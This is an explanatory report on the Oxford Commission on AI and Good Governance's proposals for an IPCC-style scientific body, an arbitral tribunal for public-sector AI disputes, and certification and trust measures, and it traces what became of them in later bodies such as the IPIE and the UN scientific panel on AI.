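According to the Oxford Internet Institute's release, the commission's final report, *AI in the Public Service*, was also available in Arabic, simplified Chinese, Japanese, French and Spanish. It is only 19 pages long and makes three recommendations:

- Governments, industry and civil society should create two international bodies, one to assess research on AI in public services and one to settle disputes about it.
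- National governments should train public servants to deal with AI and give them practical toolkits.
- Governments should strengthen public trust by running education campaigns, disclosing how they use AI and introducing an agency to certify it.

The international bodies were the most ambitious idea and take up three of the five pages of recommendations.

### The scientific advisory body

The Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance modelled its scientific advisory body on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body in which scientists review published climate research for governments. The new body would bring together computer scientists and social scientists, organise peer review of research on AI systems and how to audit them, and identify where researchers agreed. It would study whether procurement works, how AI systems perform once agencies install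 them, and how the systems affect human rights.

Suppose twenty countries use software to detect benefit fraud, and each has evaluated it differently. The scientific body could collect the evaluations, have other researchers check the methods, and publish an estimate of how often such software wrongly flags honest claimants. A government with no experts of its own could then compare a supplier's promises with that estimate before buying.

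The commissioners proposed a broader role for this body than that of the IPCC, whose reports inform governments without telling them which policies to adopt. The new body would evaluate its member states' policies and provide the evidence for standards, toolkits and certification. Some governments might hesitate to join and fund a body that would judge their policies, but the commissioners did not discuss this. They also set no timetable for its assessments. The IPCC takes years to produce each of its main reports, and in that time an agency may have replaced the software being assessed.

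### The arbitral body

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let a private tribunal decide it and to accept the result. The commissioners thought public-sector AI needed a tribunal of its own because legislation lagged behind the technology, many disputes crossed borders, and most national arbitral courts lacked the technical knowledge to judge them. They described roughly how it would work:

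1. Governments and companies opt in, either through a clause in a contract or through a general declaration. A government waives sovereign immunity, the rule that protects states from being sued without their consent. A company gives up the right to seek a different outcome elsewhere.
2. When a dispute arises, a secretariat collects the evidence. Outsiders with relevant knowledge can also make submissions.
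3. A diverse panel of judges decides the case, using standards that the scientific body would "presumably" have suggested.
4. The winner can have the award enforced abroad under the 1958 New York Convention, a treaty on foreign arbitral awards that had 168 parties at the time.

In the example of the invented council, the foreign supplier of the fraud-detection system promised that it would wrongly flag 5% of honest households, but it flags 15%, or 2,970 instead of 990. The council wants its money back, and the supplier blames the council's records. If the contract names the arbitral body, a panel with technical knowledge decides who is right. If the supplier loses and refuses to pay, the council can take the award to a court in the supplier's country, which, with a few exceptions, must enforce it without rehearing the whole case.

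The 2,970 households are in a weaker position because they have no contract with the supplier. The commissioners wanted the tribunal to resolve disputes involving the "subjects" of AI systems, but the opt-in they described was for public and private sector actors. A household could make a submission in the council's case. To bring its own case, it would probably need a government declaration broad enough to cover claims by citizens, and the commissioners did not say whether declarations should be that broad.

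The New York Convention also suits the council's claim better than a household's. Countries can restrict it to commercial disputes, and a court can refuse to enforce an award if its own law does not allow arbitration of the subject. A refund dispute would normally qualify, but a complaint that a benefits decision was discriminatory might not. The commissioners added their own limit, that governments would be bound only "within the boundaries of national laws", although they had justified the tribunal partly by arguing that national laws were too varied and contradictory to rely on.

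### Why would anyone opt in?

A government or company that expects to lose has little reason to accept a tribunal it could avoid. The commissioners answered that both sides would see the advantages of transparent standards, credible evaluations, quick decisions and globally consistent rulings.

This works well for parties that opt in before a dispute arises. When the council and its supplier sign the contract, neither knows who will later have a complaint, and both may prefer a quick decision by experts to years in a foreign court. A company that sells to thirty governments would also benefit from having one set of rulings to follow. But once the system has failed, the side with the weaker case may gain from delay and can refuse to arbitrate.

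The answer is also weak when a party can predict its role from the start. A company that knows its product is unreliable will expect to defend claims, and so will a government that plans to use AI against its critics. These are among the cases where an outside tribunal would be most useful. A supplier with more bargaining power could also insist on removing the clause.

The commissioners cited the Court of Arbitration for Sport as a precedent and praised its speed and technical skill. But athletes generally accept that court because their sports federations make it a condition of competing, and public-sector AI has no equivalent to those federations. Governments could put similar pressure on suppliers by refusing to buy from any company that rejected the tribunal, especially if several large buyers did so together, but it is much harder to see who could put that pressure on governments.

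The proposal also left two practical matters open. The tribunal's decisions were supposed to set precedents, which would require publishing them, but commercial arbitration is usually confidential. Governments and industry would ideally both fund the tribunal, though they were also the two groups most likely to appear before it. The commissioners asked for "appropriate firewalls" between the funders and the judges but did not describe any. They left the details of the tribunal to later negotiation, perhaps within the scientific body, which did not yet exist.

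### Skills and public trust

The commissioners acknowledged that training officials takes time and money. In the meantime, they wanted governments to provide toolkits with examples of good practice and simple decision charts, and to keep a central store of knowledge so that departments could learn from each other's projects. Public agencies would probably lead the regulation of design, procurement and implementation, while outside organisations worked on accountability and certification under public guidelines. The advice was sensible, but unlike the World Economic Forum, the commission did not produce a toolkit of its own.

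The commissioners wrote that public trust in AI is desirable only when the systems deserve it. They nevertheless asked governments to spend substantial sums on campaigns about beneficial uses, such as early diagnosis and traffic management. The campaigns were also supposed to address flaws and government misuse, but a government that advertises its own software has a motive to emphasize the benefits. Campaigns can also start much sooner than certification, so governments could ask the public to trust AI systems before anyone had checked them.

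Disclosure would be easier to arrange. The commissioners suggested notices on government web pages, central databases, and public lists of suppliers and of systems governments had built themselves. A resident of the invented council could then at least find out that the council used fraud-detection software and who had sold it.

Certification would cover safety and quality, continue after a system's approval, and include a public record of government systems that had fallen short. The commissioners argued that it need not discourage innovation, since auditors already certified financial trading software and video gambling machines. The comparison is imperfect because a tester can check a gambling machine against fixed rules, while a fraud detector's error rate depends on the people and records it is used on. A certificate earned in one city may therefore mean little in another. It was also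 unclear who would do the certifying. The commissioners recommended a "multisector agency", but in the text before the recommendation they suggested that a standards agency or an industry-based one might eventually be best placed. An industry-based agency would have suppliers judging one another's products, and perhaps their own.

### When the commission ended

The commission effectively ended in December 2021. The commissioners described their final report as "concluding", and their planned eighteen months were almost over. IPIE's *Howard Rosen*, a biography of the commissioner, lists his membership as 2020 to 2021. The OII's release referred to the commission's investigations in the past tense, although it also called the report "the latest" in a series, which might suggest that more would follow.

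The commission's formal closing date is unknown. There is no known closing notice, and no known publication by the commission from 2022. Its website was still online in 2026, with that year's date in a page footer. The "About" page still said that the commission "will investigate" procurement, more likely because the page had been neglected than because work was continuing.

The commissioners had proposed three immediate steps: a feasibility study for the two bodies, consultation with existing agencies, and discussions at international events over the following 36 months. The study was to estimate costs and consider where the bodies should be based and who should lead them. There is no sign that anyone carried out the study. The commissioners did not say who should do the work or pay for it, and their own project was about to finish.

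### Howard's next panel

Philip Howard later co-founded an international scientific panel on a different subject, the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE). It assesses threats to the world's supply of information, including disinformation, algorithmic manipulation and AI bias. The IPIE says it is a non-profit organisation with its legal seat in Zürich. *With Climate Panel as a Beacon, Global Group Takes On Misinformation* (Myers, 2023) reported that its launch in Washington that May brought together more than 200 researchers from 55 countries.

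Money for the new panel came soon after the commission's final report. The Sloan Foundation's *Balliol College in the University of Oxford* records a grant to Howard's college, numbered 2022, to form a panel for assessing "algorithmic bias, manipulation, and misinformation". The grant therefore funded the IPIE, not a feasibility study of the bodies the commission had proposed.

The commission and IPIE had people in common. IPIE's *Philip Howard* page lists him as president, and Rosen is vice-chair of its trustees. Safiya Noble, another commissioner, was due to join a discussion at IPIE's launch, according to the Oxford Martin School's *International Panel on the Information Environment launches at 2023 Nobel Prize Summit* (2023). Both projects also took the IPCC as a model and were interested in checking algorithms. IPIE's *Board of Trustees* page links to a scientific panel on standards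 for AI audits, a subject on which the commission had wanted more research.

Still, the IPIE did not grow out of the final report. Myers traces the idea to a talk that the other co-founder, Sheldon Himelfarb, gave at an online Nobel Foundation event in 2021, two years before the launch and months before the commission published its own plan for a body like the IPCC. If either project borrowed from the other, it may have been the commission.

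### The United Nations panel

The closest match to the proposed scientific body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the General Assembly established it by consensus on 26 August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. They were chosen from more than 2,600 applicants, and no more than two share a nationality. They serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. In March they elected as co-chairs the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa.

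The panel reports every year to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to all UN member states. It published a preliminary report a few days before the forum's first full session, scheduled for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva. *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?* (Munga, 2026) lists disruption to jobs and the concentration of AI development in a handful of countries among the risks the preliminary report covered.

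Like the body the commission proposed, the panel is modelled on the IPCC. AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026) says it aims to do for AI what the IPCC does for climate. The panel has a broader remit than the proposed body but is less involved with standards and disputes.

| | Commission's proposal (2021) | IPIE | UN panel (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI in public services | The information environment | AI in general, except military uses |
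| Form | International body with member states | Non-profit organisation | Panel established by the General Assembly |
| Policy role | Evaluate member states' policies | Evaluate possible policies | Inform governments without prescribing policy |
| Standards | Provide evidence for standards and certification | Study standards for AI audits | Set and enforce none |
| Disputes | Provide evidence to the arbitral body | None | None |

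The body the commission proposed would have given more direct help than the UN panel to a council deciding whether to buy a fraud detector. But the UN panel has a stronger claim to represent the world, which matters because the commissioners had criticised the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence as too exclusive. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists nominees from many countries, including Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Senegal, and two from China.

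Minkara, on a UN website, calls the panel the direct product of a recommendation by the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary expert group. This documented origin does not include the commission. The advisory body made its recommendation in the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), which dates the first proposal for the advisory body to 2020, the year before the commission's final report.

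Wendy Hall, one of the commissioners, is a possible link between the commission and the UN report. She put her name to a proposal for a scientific body in 2021, then helped to produce the UN report that recommended one. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists her among its 39 members, and RAi's *AI risks left unchecked, expert warns ahead of UN report* describes her as the advisory body's only British expert. No known source credits her or the commission with bringing the idea to the UN. The idea was also familiar by then. In 2018 Canada and France had announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence inspired by the IPCC, and that plan became the Global Partnership that the commissioners criticised.

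The commissioners named the UN's Summit of the Future, which they expected in September 2023, as a possible starting point for long-term cooperation. The summit took place in 2024 and adopted the Global Digital Compact, which, according to the United Nations, included a commitment to create the scientific panel. Naming the summit showed good judgment about timing, but it is not evidence of the commission's influence, because the meeting of world leaders was already on the calendar.

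The AI for Good Global Commission has a similar name to the Oxford commission. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies, launched it on 2 July 2026 with forty members from government, business and international organisations. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda is a co-chair, and the members include digital ministers from Namibia, Nigeria and Togo. The Oxford commission had no serving politicians or African members. The new commission's task is to find practical ways to strengthen trust, support responsible innovation and enhance human abilities. Munga, who does not mention the Oxford commission, traces the new commission to the agency's earlier one on broadband, which made more than seventy recommendations over fifteen years but missed several of its main targets.

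No commissioner is known to sit on the UN panel or the AI for Good commission. None of these newer institutions settles disputes between governments, suppliers and citizens, and no government or company appears to have taken up the proposal for an arbitral body.

### Evidence of influence

Some people read the commission's research. In June 2022 Vogl's paper on British councils was available on Knowledge Hub, an online network for public servants, where one user called it "well written". Larsen (2022), a doctoral researcher at Copenhagen Business School, wrote a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute of the paper on European standards. He attributed the paper to Oxford Information Labs, where it was written, so his summary did not clearly draw attention to the commission. Neither example shows that an official changed a decision after reading the work.

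By December 2024, two of the commissioners, Rumman Chowdhury and Julian King, were on the advisory board of the Oxford Internet Institute, which had convened the commission, according to the institute's *Two new members appointed to OII Advisory Board* (2024). Chowdhury was also the United States' Science Envoy for Artificial Intelligence. These posts show that both remained prominent in the field, but they were already prominent before joining the commission.

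No government or parliamentary document is known to cite the commission. This is limited evidence of failure, because the commission also worked through briefings and submissions to public agencies. The commissioners did not name the agencies, which makes it hard to find the submissions or check whether anyone acted on them.
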